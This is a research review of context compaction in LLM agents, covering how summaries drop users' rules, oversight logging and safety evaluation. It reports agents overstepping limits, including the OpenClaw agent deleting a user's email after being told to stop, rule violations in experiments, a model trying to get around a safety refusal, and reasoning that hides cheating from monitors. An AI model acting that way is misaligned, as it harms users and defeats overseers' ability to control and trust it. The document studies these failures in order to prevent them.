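Li and colleagues report that CompactionRL was part of the reinforcement learning for GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, but they give scores only for two smaller models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, also lists reinforcement learning "with compaction" among the techniques behind GLM-5.2 and its successor, GLM-5.3. The article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* describes the training data and methods specific to GLM-5.2 as undisclosed. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, lists a context window of one million tokens, more than twelve times the largest budget in Li and colleagues' compacted training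 runs. The compaction trigger used in GLM-5.2's training is therefore unknown.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google seem to have said little about whether their newest flagship models were trained with compaction. InfoQ's *Claude Opus 4.6 Introduces Adaptive Reasoning and Context Compaction for Long-Running Agents* (2026) presents compaction as a feature of the release. But a service can summarize any model's history, so the feature is not evidence that the model was trained with it.

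### How much the schemes differ

Customers can greatly change the compaction scheme even within one company's service. Anthropic starts compaction at 150,000 tokens by default, but customers can set any threshold from 50,000 up. The default prompt asks for "the state, next steps, learnings etc.", and a customer's instructions replace it completely.

Harnesses from different developers vary more. Of the 29 compaction prompts that Min and Chen collected, 18 list decisions as something to include in the summary and 17 list remaining work. Six don't mention decisions, remaining work, facts, or the user's goals. Some harnesses also differ in what the agent should do with the summary. OpenAI's Codex command-line tool prompts the model to include "clear next steps". Hermes Agent, an open-source harness, puts a notice before each summary telling the model to treat it as background, not as active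 instructions. An agent that learned to carry out the next steps in its summaries would have to suppress that habit in Hermes.

Missing entries cause a subtler problem. If the agent's training summaries always listed the code that a planned change would affect, then under a harness that never asks for such a list, the agent may take its absence to mean that the change is safe to make. A student that learned from a teacher's more complete summaries has a similar problem.

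### Summaries from a different author

Li and colleagues' summarizer test, mentioned at the start, changed one part of a compaction scheme at a time. The agent was always GLM-4.7-Flash, which had not yet had any reinforcement learning with compaction.

| Model that wrote the summaries | SWE-bench Verified, % solved | Summaries per task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 55.5 | 1.01 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash (the agent itself) | 50.5 | 1.08 |
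| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49.0 | 1.13 |

The agent did better with summaries from one unfamiliar summarizer than with its own, so it doesn't need text in its own style. The 5-point gain is ten tasks out of 200, about as large as the gain from CompactionRL, which brought the same model to 56.0. The 1.5-point loss with the other summarizer is three tasks and could be chance.

Summaries contain plans as well as facts, so the better summarizer, a stronger coding model, may have solved part of the problem for the agent. This help would still be useful to a developer, but it makes the test a poor measure of how well an agent reads unfamiliar summaries.

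This agent also hadn't been trained with any compaction scheme, so the result doesn't show how a trained agent handles a change of scheme. After CompactionRL, the agent might be better adapted to its own summaries, and Qwen3.5-27B's summaries might help less or even hurt. Li and colleagues don't report testing this.

### Frontier models in an outside harness

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran four released models in the open-source harness OpenCode and changed its compaction rules. In PaperBench, one of the benchmarks they used, an agent must reproduce a machine-learning paper, and the result is scored from 0 to 1.

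Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same on it whether compaction started at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. The fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rarely compacted at all. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 with the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens up, where it matched the others. It belongs to the Codex line, which OpenAI recommends for Codex-like harnesses. If it learned to compact only near the end of its 400,000-token window, a trigger at 40% of the window would be unlike its training, which would be consistent with the lower score. But it is also the oldest of the four models and has the smallest window, and its scores on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild command-line programs, stayed roughly flat across thresholds.

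The lower threshold also led to far more compactions. The GPT models averaged 15 to 28 per run at 160,000 tokens. At 380,000, they and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.7 to 2.0. The higher threshold is only 2.4 times the lower one, so the threshold alone can't explain the difference. Agents may have re-read files after each compaction, filling the window again sooner.

Salle and colleagues then kept the 160,000-token threshold and varied the method:

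- **Saving the full history to a file** before each summary left the PaperBench scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 about the same, but lowered GPT-5.3-Codex from 0.38 to about 0.24.
- **Deleting old reasoning** before the summary lowered GPT-5.4 from 0.59 to 0.43, and didn't lower the other two.

The file result is odd because this method keeps everything that ordinary summarization would keep. If the drop is real, it must come from how the model behaves when a summary mentions such a file. Salle and colleagues conclude that a method that works with one model may not work with another. That seems a sensible default, but each PaperBench score comes from at most six runs (three papers, two runs each), so any single difference between scores is weak evidence.

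A more radical change of scheme affected accuracy less than one might expect. *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) describes Context Window Lifecycle, a method in which no model writes a summary. Instead, the agent calls a tool to mark where each stretch of work begins and ends. It labels the stretch as exploration or action and names the earlier exploration that an action depends on. When the context exceeds 80,000 tokens, a fixed program deletes material from the oldest finished actions first, since their effects are already on disk. The program keeps an exploration until it has deleted every action that depends on that exploration.

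Semenov and Dorofeev gave this scheme to GPT-5.4 without training the model on it. The agent worked through all 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks in a single session and solved 68.25%, compared with 68.40% when it started each task afresh. On three other benchmarks, the differences ranged from 3 points better to 3 points worse. But the tasks are independent, so deleting an old task's history removes nothing the agent still needs, and its context often stayed small within a single task. The test shows that an unfamiliar tool and unfamiliar gaps in the history didn't break the agent, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when the agent loses information it still needs.

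The agent's behavior seemed to change. In some sessions it explored less thoroughly than without the scheme. In longer sessions it sometimes went back over material it had already marked, or repeated actions without making progress. Semenov and Dorofeev suspect that the marking task mildly confused the model, but they couldn't separate this from its ordinary planning failures. Such changes may not show up in a benchmark that records only the final result. With a budget of about 50,000 tokens, for example, accuracy didn't measurably fall, but tasks took up to twice as long because the agent re-explored code.

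Another hint comes from tests of GLM-5.3 by Zhang and colleagues, who developed the SumOne summarizer. In OpenCode, the model solved 74% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with its full history and 61% with its own summaries, which were triggered at 32,000 tokens. Three other models lost 11 or 12 points in the same test. If SemiAnalysis is right that GLM-5.3 was trained with compaction, that training gave it no visible advantage under this scheme.

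### Training across several schemes

One response is to vary the scheme during training. For each rollout, the trainer draws a compaction rule fₖ with probability pₖ and maximizes the average reward over all of them:

J = Σₖ pₖ E[ R | fₖ ]

Each compaction rule could have its own trigger, prompt, summarizer and number of recent turns it keeps. Each rollout's update uses the contexts that its own rule produced, so the update is correct for that rule.

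An agent trained this way can't rely on the quirks of any one format. It has a reason to check files when a summary leaves something out, because under some of the rules an omission isn't evidence either way. But it gets fewer attempts under each rule, and a rule that discards a needed fact will still cause failures however much the agent practises.

Varied schemes also make group averages noisier. Suppose an agent attempts a task four times under a gentle rule and four times under a harsh one, succeeding three times under the gentle rule and once under the harsh rule. Compared with all eight attempts, every success has an advantage of +1 and every failure −1, so outputs under the harsh rule average −0.5 merely because the rule is harsh. The effect of this offset cancels over many rollouts because the contexts are correct, but it adds noise until then. If the trainer compares each attempt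 only with others under the same rule, the single success under the harsh rule gets +1.73 and the three failures get −0.58 each, which average to zero. However, each average is then based on four attempts instead of eight.

No published study seems to compare an agent trained on varied schemes with one trained on a single scheme by testing both on a scheme new to them. The nearest results involve small changes. RECAP's agent trained with 32,000-token windows and still did well with 16,000-token ones. MEMENTO's agent learned to work from its notes alone and did better when the harness also kept recent turns. Both agents still wrote their own summaries or notes in the usual way, so these results provide little evidence of how an agent would perform with an unfamiliar prompt or summarizer.

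### SumOne: a compressor for any agent

Many developers can't retrain their agent because they use it through an API, but they can still change what it reads after a compaction. SumOne does this by training a summarizer, which it rewards when a second, fixed model can reconstruct hidden parts of the history from the summary.

The summarizer has only 2 billion parameters and the second model has 9 billion. Zhang and colleagues hide half of each history, in blocks of about 512 tokens, and a judge model scores two things for each hidden block: recall r, the share of the original content that the reconstruction recovers, and precision p, the share of the reconstruction that the original supports. The reward for a summary S is

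R(S) = average of (r + p) − λ |S| / L

where |S| is its length and L the maximum length. The first part can reach 2. With λ = 0.1, the best of the values they tried, a summary that fills the whole budget loses only 0.1. So the reward favors including more detail whenever it noticeably improves the reconstruction.

The indirect test seems to improve results. With the reconstruction reward, the small model scored 0.59 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.48 on DeepSearchQA, a web-search test. When the judge instead rated each summary as a whole, the same model scored 0.54 and 0.41.

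The table gives SumOne's results with five agents in OpenCode. SWE-bench scores are the share of tasks solved, and DeepSearchQA scores are F1, which combines precision and recall of the answers.

| Agent | SWE-bench: full history | Own summaries | SumOne | DeepSearchQA: full history | Own summaries | SumOne |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
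| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

SumOne beat the agent's own summaries in all ten comparisons, by 3 to 8 points. The paper gives no margins of error, but ten results in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, SumOne also cut the estimated cost of a SWE-bench task from $0.286 to $0.071. The real saving is probably smaller, because the estimate ignores providers' discounts for repeated text, and an agent that keeps its full history repeats the most text.

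SumOne's advantage over the agent's own summaries depended more on the harness than on the agent. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on DeepSearchQA, SumOne led by 7 points in OpenHands, 4 in OpenCode and 1 in DeepSeek's harness, and tied in Codex. So even a compressor designed to work anywhere needs to be tested in the harness where it will run.

### SJC: removing entries without a source

Min and Chen also leave the summarizer unchanged and only delete parts of its output. They traced 35 failed runs of an agent that used an ordinary summary prompt. In 29 of them, the agent caused the failure by acting on a particular summary entry, and tool results supported only four of those entries.

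In one task, the user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log, except that they hadn't meditated today. The summary turned this into an instruction to leave meditation out, so the agent deleted the line instead of changing the answer to "no".

Their method, Source-Judged Compaction (SJC), splits each new summary into entries and uses a keyword search to find relevant tool results. A small judge model called Jev then estimates the probability that each entry contains information from those results or from the previous summary. SJC deletes entries with a probability below 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged. It deleted 13% to 21% of entries.

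The next table shows the percentage of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs, a measure of reliability. OfficeBench consists of office tasks across several applications.

| Agent and benchmark | Full history | Ordinary summary | SJC with Jev | SJC with the agent's own model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, AppWorld | 78.6 | 64.3 | 73.2 | 75.6 |
| MiniMax-M3, AppWorld | 73.8 | 55.4 | 62.5 | 50.0 |
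| GPT-5.6 Luna, OfficeBench | 75.8 | 68.4 | 73.7 | 60.0 |
| MiniMax-M3, OfficeBench | 72.6 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 70.5 |

With Jev, SJC improved reliability in all four settings. The average success rate rose by 1.1 to 5.3 points in three of them and fell by 1.0 point in the fourth. On OfficeBench, 2.1 points is two tasks out of 95, so the AppWorld gains are stronger evidence. The context windows were also very small, at 4,096 and 2,048 tokens.

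Using the agent's own model as the judge gave the best result in the first setting but did worse than no filtering in the other three. The effect of a deletion can also depend on the agent. In one AppWorld task, SJC removed a note restricting a text message to newly registered recipients. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered the restriction from the task instruction, which always stays in its context. MiniMax-M3 didn't, and failed two of three runs.

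SJC could also create a mismatch, because it kept between 28.5% and 64.9% of open to-do items, depending on the setting. Composer's published example summary includes a detailed list of what to try next, so an agent like it may have learned to depend on such lists. Deleting half of a list might remove bad plans, but it would also leave the agent with a kind of summary it had rarely seen in training.

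### Combining the two responses

Zhang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the agent itself on search and coding tasks, with different compressors. The table compares the scores of the agent, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, before and after this training. The untrained 2B model is the one SumOne started from, given only a prompt.

| Compressor | DeepSearchQA before | DeepSearchQA after | SWE-bench before | SWE-bench after |
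|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own summaries | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Untrained 2B model | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| CoMem | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| SumOne | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.68 |

Replacing the agent's own summaries with SumOne's added 4 points on DeepSearchQA and 3 on SWE-bench. Training the agent while it kept writing its own summaries added 13 and 9. After training, switching to SumOne's summaries still helped on SWE-bench but no longer on DeepSearchQA, presumably because the agent had learned to write better summaries itself.

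Some of the gain from training would have come without compaction, since the agent also practised searching and coding. The paper gives no score for an agent trained on full histories. It also doesn't report how an agent trained with one of these compressors performs with another.

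## Do constraints and safe habits learned on full histories survive compaction?

Compaction often removes a user's rules, because a rule may exist only in the text that the summary replaces. Safe habits learned in training survive much better. In the invoice example, the user said that the database layout must not change. The summary might omit this rule, or the agent might treat a rule in a summary as less binding than a direct instruction. The summary might also still forbid the change after the user has allowed it. Checking whether the finished importer works might not reveal any of these failures.

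### The OpenClaw case

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, reported that her AI agent, the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw, had started deleting her email (posts quoted in Willison, 2026). Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. By her account, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction. Her screenshots show it running bulk-deletion commands while she tells it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

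The compaction explanation is Yue's own, and the quoted posts don't include the summary that would confirm it. Losing the first instruction also wouldn't explain why the agent carried on after she typed "Do not do that". TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails and later admitted its mistake, but neither detail appears in the posts Willison quotes. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only a reported attempt to delete emails.

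### When the summary drops the rule

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment modelled on this case. An agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox under the same kind of rule. The harness compacted the agent's history at 100,000 tokens, and a scripted message such as "continue" then prompted the agent to carry on. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterward. Compaction may not explain the whole increase, because "continue" can sound like approval and the agent never received such a message with its full history intact.

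*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) ran that comparison with seven models. In each session, the model receives a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, then routine work, and then a request to do something the rule forbids. With the full history in context, no model broke the rule in 189 sessions. After compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of sessions, compared with 47% when they had never received it. Rates after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

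Rule-breaking depended more on which model wrote the summaries than on which model acted as the agent. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of sessions when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's, though each figure comes from only 15 sessions.

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents summaries that either included or omitted the limits on what the agents were allowed to do. The agents then did simulated operations work, such as restoring a faulty production system. The table shows the share of sessions with a violation for each of the three experiments.

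| Experiment | Full history | Compacted, rule kept | Compacted, rule dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, one model | 0% of 100 | 8% of 25 | 37% of 75 |
| Chen, five of the seven models | 0% of 135 | 0% of 90 | 38% of 315 |
| Ying and colleagues, five models | 0% of 100 | 0% of 100 | 87% of 100 |

Two-thirds of Chen's compacted sessions in this table also contained text planted to push the rule out of the summary. The 87% comes from four kinds of task on which agents had already broken rules especially often; across ten kinds, the rate was 62%. These figures show how much an omission matters, but not how often summaries omit rules.

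Estimates of how often that happens differ widely. Wang and colleagues inserted rules into conversations of about 100,000 tokens, and the summaries kept 17% of the rules on average. Many of those conversations were made by joining separate ones, so a summarizer could easily have treated an early rule as part of a finished task. Salle and colleagues studied 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% of the users' 269 constraints survived the next compaction. Summaries dropped 6% of requirements for what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone, the group that the rule about the database layout belongs to.

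Summaries also omit more constraints as compactions accumulate. ProgramBench prohibits copying the reference program, using the internet and submitting unoriginal work. In Salle and colleagues' runs, the first summary omitted an average of 0.9 of these three rules and the tenth omitted 1.9, although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7 per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.5. The cheating began before the first compaction, so the missing rules didn't start it. An agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to include it in a summary.

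In Chen's tasks, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for actions that models often refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number. A model can follow a habit it learned in training without a reminder in its context, but training can't teach it a rule that a particular user has just made up.

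### When the rule is in view and the agent still breaks it

In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted emails in two of the 25 sessions whose summaries kept the rule. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with the same summaries and mailboxes, but restated the rule in the first message after compaction. The agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions.

The rule was then a direct instruction from the user, so the agent giving less weight to summaries can't be the whole explanation. The summary may have contradicted the rule. In one published session, the summary had changed the request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional and spam emails. The experiment doesn't test the same wording in both a summary and a user message, which would directly measure how much weight the agent gives each.

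Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, found something similar with small open models. When a summary contained a planted false approval, adding the true permissions at the end only partly prevented unauthorized actions. By contrast, Ying and colleagues' agents committed no violations when the summary gave their limits in full and nothing in it suggested otherwise.

### When the rule is out of date

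Summaries can also preserve a permission that someone has withdrawn. In one of Chu's tasks, a manager approved a rename and withdrew his approval two steps later. The summary still listed his approval, and the agent went ahead with the rename in two of four runs. Two AI readers confirmed false approvals in 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of another's. Of 42 such cases Chu traced, 18 followed a withdrawn approval and 21 followed a comment from someone with no authority to approve.

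Replacing the false approvals with neutral text cut unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. The effect may be smaller than the first figure suggests, because Chu planned the pooled analysis behind it only after seeing the data, and the drop in the later set was smaller.

Long-term memory stores have the same problem. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan and Guo, 2026) tested 49 combinations of memory system and model. In 48 of them, the store kept a claim but lost the limits on how an agent could use it. For example, a passing remark could become a standing instruction. Without labels for the authority behind each memory, agents took unauthorized actions in 50.3% of tests on average.

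In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested how agents handle outdated prohibitions. Each agent inherited six short notes and could look up the source records of two before making a decision. One note forbade a discount because an earlier discount had lost customers, but a newer record had lifted the ban. In the main run, six models looked up that note's source in about one in five episodes and followed the outdated ban in 77% of episodes. When Nakayashiki used one of the two lookups to show them the right record, they failed to make the choice it supported in only 3% of episodes.

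The agents could therefore use the correction but seldom looked for it. With four lookups instead of two, they usually did. In a variant of the test, a one-sentence instruction to prefer notes that limit a possible action worked about as well as choosing the record for them, even though the instruction didn't reveal which note was outdated.

*Supersede* (Patel, 2026) tested recall of facts that had changed, rather than rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 92% of 78 questions correctly with the whole conversation in view, but 77% when it could use only its own notes, which it rewrote after each session and kept within 300 characters. Because every question concerned a changed fact, the test can't distinguish trouble with updates from ordinary forgetting. In the published examples, the agent had lost the fact altogether.

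Patel then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to keep such notes, rewarding it for answering from the current value. After training on invented conversations, the model answered 13 of 78 questions about real ones correctly, up from 7. This is a small example of matched training, since the model worked from the same kind of notes in training and in use. However, the gain is only six questions, from a single run.

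Storing every version of a fact isn't enough either. *Ground Truth First* (2026) reports 72 correct answers out of 81 with a store of dated versions and 79 with histories written in ordinary prose. The dated store also returned the old values, which could mislead the model.

Coding agents can trust old experience too much as well. In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent memories of earlier tasks in the same software project. On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed without memory, one memory system, A-Mem, produced gains of 11.4% and losses of 6.3%. The losses occurred mainly because the agent reused a remembered approach without checking whether it fitted the current code. The researchers switched compaction off, so these results concern memory across tasks rather than summaries within a single task.

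### Why the task reward may not teach a summary to keep a rule

Suppose a run reaches a point where the rule matters with probability q. The agent breaks the rule with probability v_d if the summary dropped it and v_k if the summary kept it, and each violation costs L in reward on average. Keeping the rule then raises the average reward by

G = q (v_d − v_k) L

In the invoice task, the agent might have a reason to change the database layout in one run out of 20. Suppose that in those runs it changes the layout 40% of the time without the rule and never with it, and that a violation lowers the reward by 0.5 on average. Then G = 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.01. In the earlier payroll example, the trainer needed about a hundred summaries to detect a reward difference of 0.2. Detecting a difference one-twentieth as large takes 400 times as many, or about 40,000.

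If the tests don't check the layout, L is zero and the reward provides no training signal about the rule. If changing the layout makes the tests easier to pass, L is negative, and training favors summaries that leave the rule out. The same could happen on ProgramBench, where copying the reference program would help an agent pass the tests.

RECAP's distortion signal could make each relevant run more useful for training, since it can penalize an omission even if the tests pass. But it helps only if a decision about the layout comes up before the next compaction. In most runs no such decision would come up, so dropping the rule would cause no measurable distortion.

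### What training can repair and what the harness must keep

Training can plausibly help when the information is still available to the agent. A trainer could write tasks where the agent faces a forbidden shortcut after compaction, or where someone withdraws a rule halfway through, and then score violations as well as success. This could teach the agent to obey rules in summaries, check whether old ones still apply, and write summaries that keep them. It is unclear whether current methods already do some of this, because Li et al. and Jiang et al. report task success but not how often their agents broke users' rules.

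Training can't restore a rule that is missing from the agent's context and that the agent can't look up. The agent could learn to ask before any risky change, but that would annoy users who had already allowed the change.

The harness can avoid this problem by pinning the rule, which means copying its exact words into every new context. In Chen's experiments, pinning reduced violations to 0% and took about 47 tokens. In a separate test, agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. Some harnesses already keep the original task instruction word for word, but that doesn't protect a rule the user adds later, such as at turn 30.

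Wang and colleagues therefore use a small model to read every user message and add any rules it finds to a separate list. The list captured 90% to 95% of the rules. Attaching it to the summaries raised compliance from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The questions had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The small model reads only user messages, so it would miss a rule in a file or a tool result. As described, it also never removes rules, so a withdrawn rule would stay on the list.

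A pinned list therefore needs a reliable way to remove rules and a record of who set each one and what it covers. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) argues that if the applicable rules don't fit in the context, the harness should stop rather than shorten them.

An agent can still ignore a pinned rule, just as the inbox agent sometimes ignored a restated one. For actions that the user can't undo, the harness can enforce the rule regardless of what the summary contains, for example by disabling the delete command until the user approves.

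## What must an overseer record and read when the agent works from summaries?

When an agent compacts its history, its overseer, whether a person or a monitoring model, needs both the full history, which shows what the user said and what the agent did, and the working context, which shows what information the agent had when it acted. An overseer with only one of these records can judge an action too harshly or too leniently.

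### One action, two verdicts

Suppose the agent in the invoice example deletes a folder called old_imports at turn 43, just after the first compaction. The table gives two invented histories that could lead to this deletion.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Turn 20: keep the folder until I've checked it | Turn 20: the same. Turn 35: I've checked it, you can delete it |
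| Summary after turn 42 | "old_imports is temporary output, delete when finished" | "User wants old_imports kept until checked" |
| Verdict from the full history | Reckless | Permitted |
| Verdict from the working context | Reasonable | Reckless |

In the first run, the agent deleted something the user wanted to keep, but nothing in its context at turn 43 gave it a reason not to. The agent made its mistake earlier, when it wrote the summary with the user's message still in its context. In the second run, the user has no complaint, and a reader of the transcript would find nothing to investigate. But the agent ignored a prohibition in its context, and it might do the same when the prohibition still applies.

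Sometimes an agent fails to check with the user because of the harness. In Li and colleagues' set-up, the text around each summary includes an instruction to continue "without asking any further questions". An overseer who can't read that text may blame the agent instead.

Monitoring models already make mistakes of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a monitor judged whether a model needed the user's confirmation for an action. When the monitor had only the inputs and the model's reasoning, it sometimes made mistakes because the user gave approval in a later message that it couldn't read. In other cases, a monitor lost track of whether the user gave approval before or after the model ran the code.

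### What the log has to contain

To judge an action and replay it later, an overseer needs:

- the exact tokens of the working context, with the model version and sampling settings
- each summary, the name of the model that wrote it, and any reasoning that model wrote first
- the prompt that requested the summary, and the text the harness put around it
- what triggered the compaction, and whether the harness fell back on another method
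- the removed text, in order and linked to the summary that replaced it
- a copy of the files and other data the agent was working on

The log can preserve the exact contexts without storing a separate copy for every model call. It can store each branch of the run once and mark where each call ended. For the invoice run, this takes only 12% more tokens than a single joined record.

The record of triggers and fallbacks would have helped in the training campaign described in *T1*, where nearly all full summaries failed and runs grew longer. Longer runs can also mean that the agent is doing more useful work, or that the reward encourages repetition. A developer who guessed wrong and penalized length would not fix the failing summaries. *T1* therefore recommends checking what the agent remembers after each compaction before changing the reward.

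An overseer needs the removed text to find out where a rule disappeared. *TrajectoryDB* (2026) explains that an investigator has to rebuild the context from before each compaction to identify which compaction dropped the information. Testing whether another compaction method would have kept the rule also requires the original history.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes how to replay a run from a changed step. The log links each action to the reasoning behind it and each result to the action that produced it. If someone changes step 17, the software starts from the saved state at step 16 and repeats only the work that depended on the change. It keeps the original branch as evidence.

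An investigator can use such a replay to test whether a summary caused an action. In the first run above, they would restore the files, add the user's message to the summary and let the agent choose again. They would need to replay both the original and corrected summaries many times, because the model's choices vary randomly between runs. If the agent deleted the folder in 18 of 20 replays with the original summary and in 1 of 20 with the corrected one, the summary would be the likely cause.

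Replays also need a substitute for tools that act on the outside world. OpenAI reran the last turn of 54,218 internal coding tasks with a language model simulating the tools. When another model had to pick the real run from each pair of real and simulated runs, it picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

If an agent can search its earlier context windows, the log has to include the searches and their results, because a fact in an old window is part of the agent's context only if a search returned it. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Codex can let the model keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows for details the notes left out. The feature was experimental at launch, and OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026)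 uses a similar archive, and its software records which steps it retrieved, the failure that prompted the retrieval and the scores that determined the choice.

Memory files can also change after the agent has read them. *ContextNest* (2026) therefore records the address, version and author of each document an agent reads, along with when it was last edited and when the agent read it. Without such records, an auditor can inspect only the memory's current contents, as the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out.

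Existing definitions of an audit log don't guarantee that it includes the working context. *Auditable Agents* (2026) uses "execution context" to mean details such as a step's approval state or its chain of callers. The text the model read would have to be in a separate field for the step's input.

### Safety tests in short sessions

An evaluator can create the same mismatch as a trainer. If every test session fits in one context window, the agent always works from the full history, including all its instructions. An agent that obeys every rule in such tests may still break rules in long sessions, because compaction often removes the rules from its context.

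OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes a model that the company trained to work through compaction. The table shows how much the card's tests used compaction.

| Tests | Use of compaction |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cybersecurity tests | Up to 10 context windows |
| Cybersecurity tests by the company Irregular | Not fully used |
| Autonomy tests by METR, a research organization | Available, but perhaps not fully used |
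| Deception and sabotage tests by Apollo Research | Repeated with compaction for tasks where a run had exceeded 100,000 tokens |
| Disallowed content, jailbreaks, prompt injection and destructive actions | Not mentioned |

The tests of the model's capabilities therefore used compaction more clearly than most tests of its behavior. OpenAI found that the model did significantly better than its predecessors on cybersecurity tasks and credited its use of several context windows. Irregular found it similar to GPT-5 or slightly weaker, since it solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and GPT-5 solved 11. The two sets of tests differ, so compaction may not explain the difference in results. METR tried compaction and found no significant improvement over its usual set-up in the time it had. OpenAI's safety advisers recommended continuing to make sure that outside testers can bring out the model's full abilities.

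Apollo's tests come closest to checking behavior under compaction. Performance rose slightly overall but fell in some settings. Apollo also found that the software around the model didn't significantly affect deception rates, but the card gives no separate rates for compacted sessions.

Compaction could greatly affect tests of destructive actions. OpenAI trained the model alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded it for not reverting them. After a compaction, the agent may find an edit in a file without any record of who made it. A matching test would place the user's edit before the compaction and give the agent a reason to revert it afterward.

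The chapter on alignment tests in the GPT-6 Astra card doesn't mention compaction. One of these tests starts immediately after a safety check has refused an action. Astra never tried to get around the refusal, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. This is good evidence about how Astra treats a refusal it has just received, but much weaker evidence about how it treats one from 40 turns ago that a summary may have left out. OpenAI warns that finding no failures in these tests doesn't establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

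The 54,218 replayed tasks are closer to ordinary use, since OpenAI ran them in its production coding harness. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, or 0.063% of tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The card doesn't report how many of those tasks included a compaction. If 5% did, that would be about 2,700 tasks, with only 1.7 flags expected at the average rate. Even a doubled rate in compacted sessions would be hard to distinguish from chance.

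An evaluator therefore has to run enough compacted sessions to measure them separately. If no violation occurs in n independent sessions, the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate is approximately 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% after ten compactions would take about 300 sessions of ten compactions each without a violation, no matter how many short sessions the agent has passed.

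### Can an overseer trust a trained summary?

A summary could save the overseer from reading the full history, but only if it is readable and accurate. Training on the final reward alone doesn't directly protect either quality. The summary affects the reward only through what the agent does next. Let m be a clear summary and m′ a cryptic one. If the agent would act the same way after either, then

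E[R | m] = E[R | m′]

and the trainer has no reason to prefer the clear one. For example, m might explain that the user wants the database layout left alone, while m′ contains only "plan B", which the agent has learned to treat as the same instruction. Li and colleagues also set to zero the usual KL penalty for departing from the starting model. Such a penalty would slow a change in writing style, although it wouldn't check whether the summary is true.

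One reply is that a summary has to remain usable by the agent, which learned language mostly from human writing and can already work from ordinary prose. The available results fit this. Li and colleagues' trained agent solved 66.0% of SWE-bench Verified tasks when its new context included no recent turns verbatim, and 66.4% when it included two, so its summaries preserved most of what it needed. With CoMem, GLM-4.7 did almost as well with a summarizer trained for a different agent as with its own, so those summaries weren't in a code that only one agent could use.

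An overseer may need details that the agent doesn't need to finish the task, such as who approved a deletion or which failing test the agent decided to ignore. Text can also become less informative while staying in plain English. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning gives a monitor less evidence than GPT-5.6 Sol's, mostly because it is shorter and often omits or weakens the evidence the monitor needs. In one coding test, Astra often described a way to cheat as ordinary code restructuring, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it a way around the rules. These findings are about reasoning, but the same wording in a summary would also mislead, even though it is easy to read.

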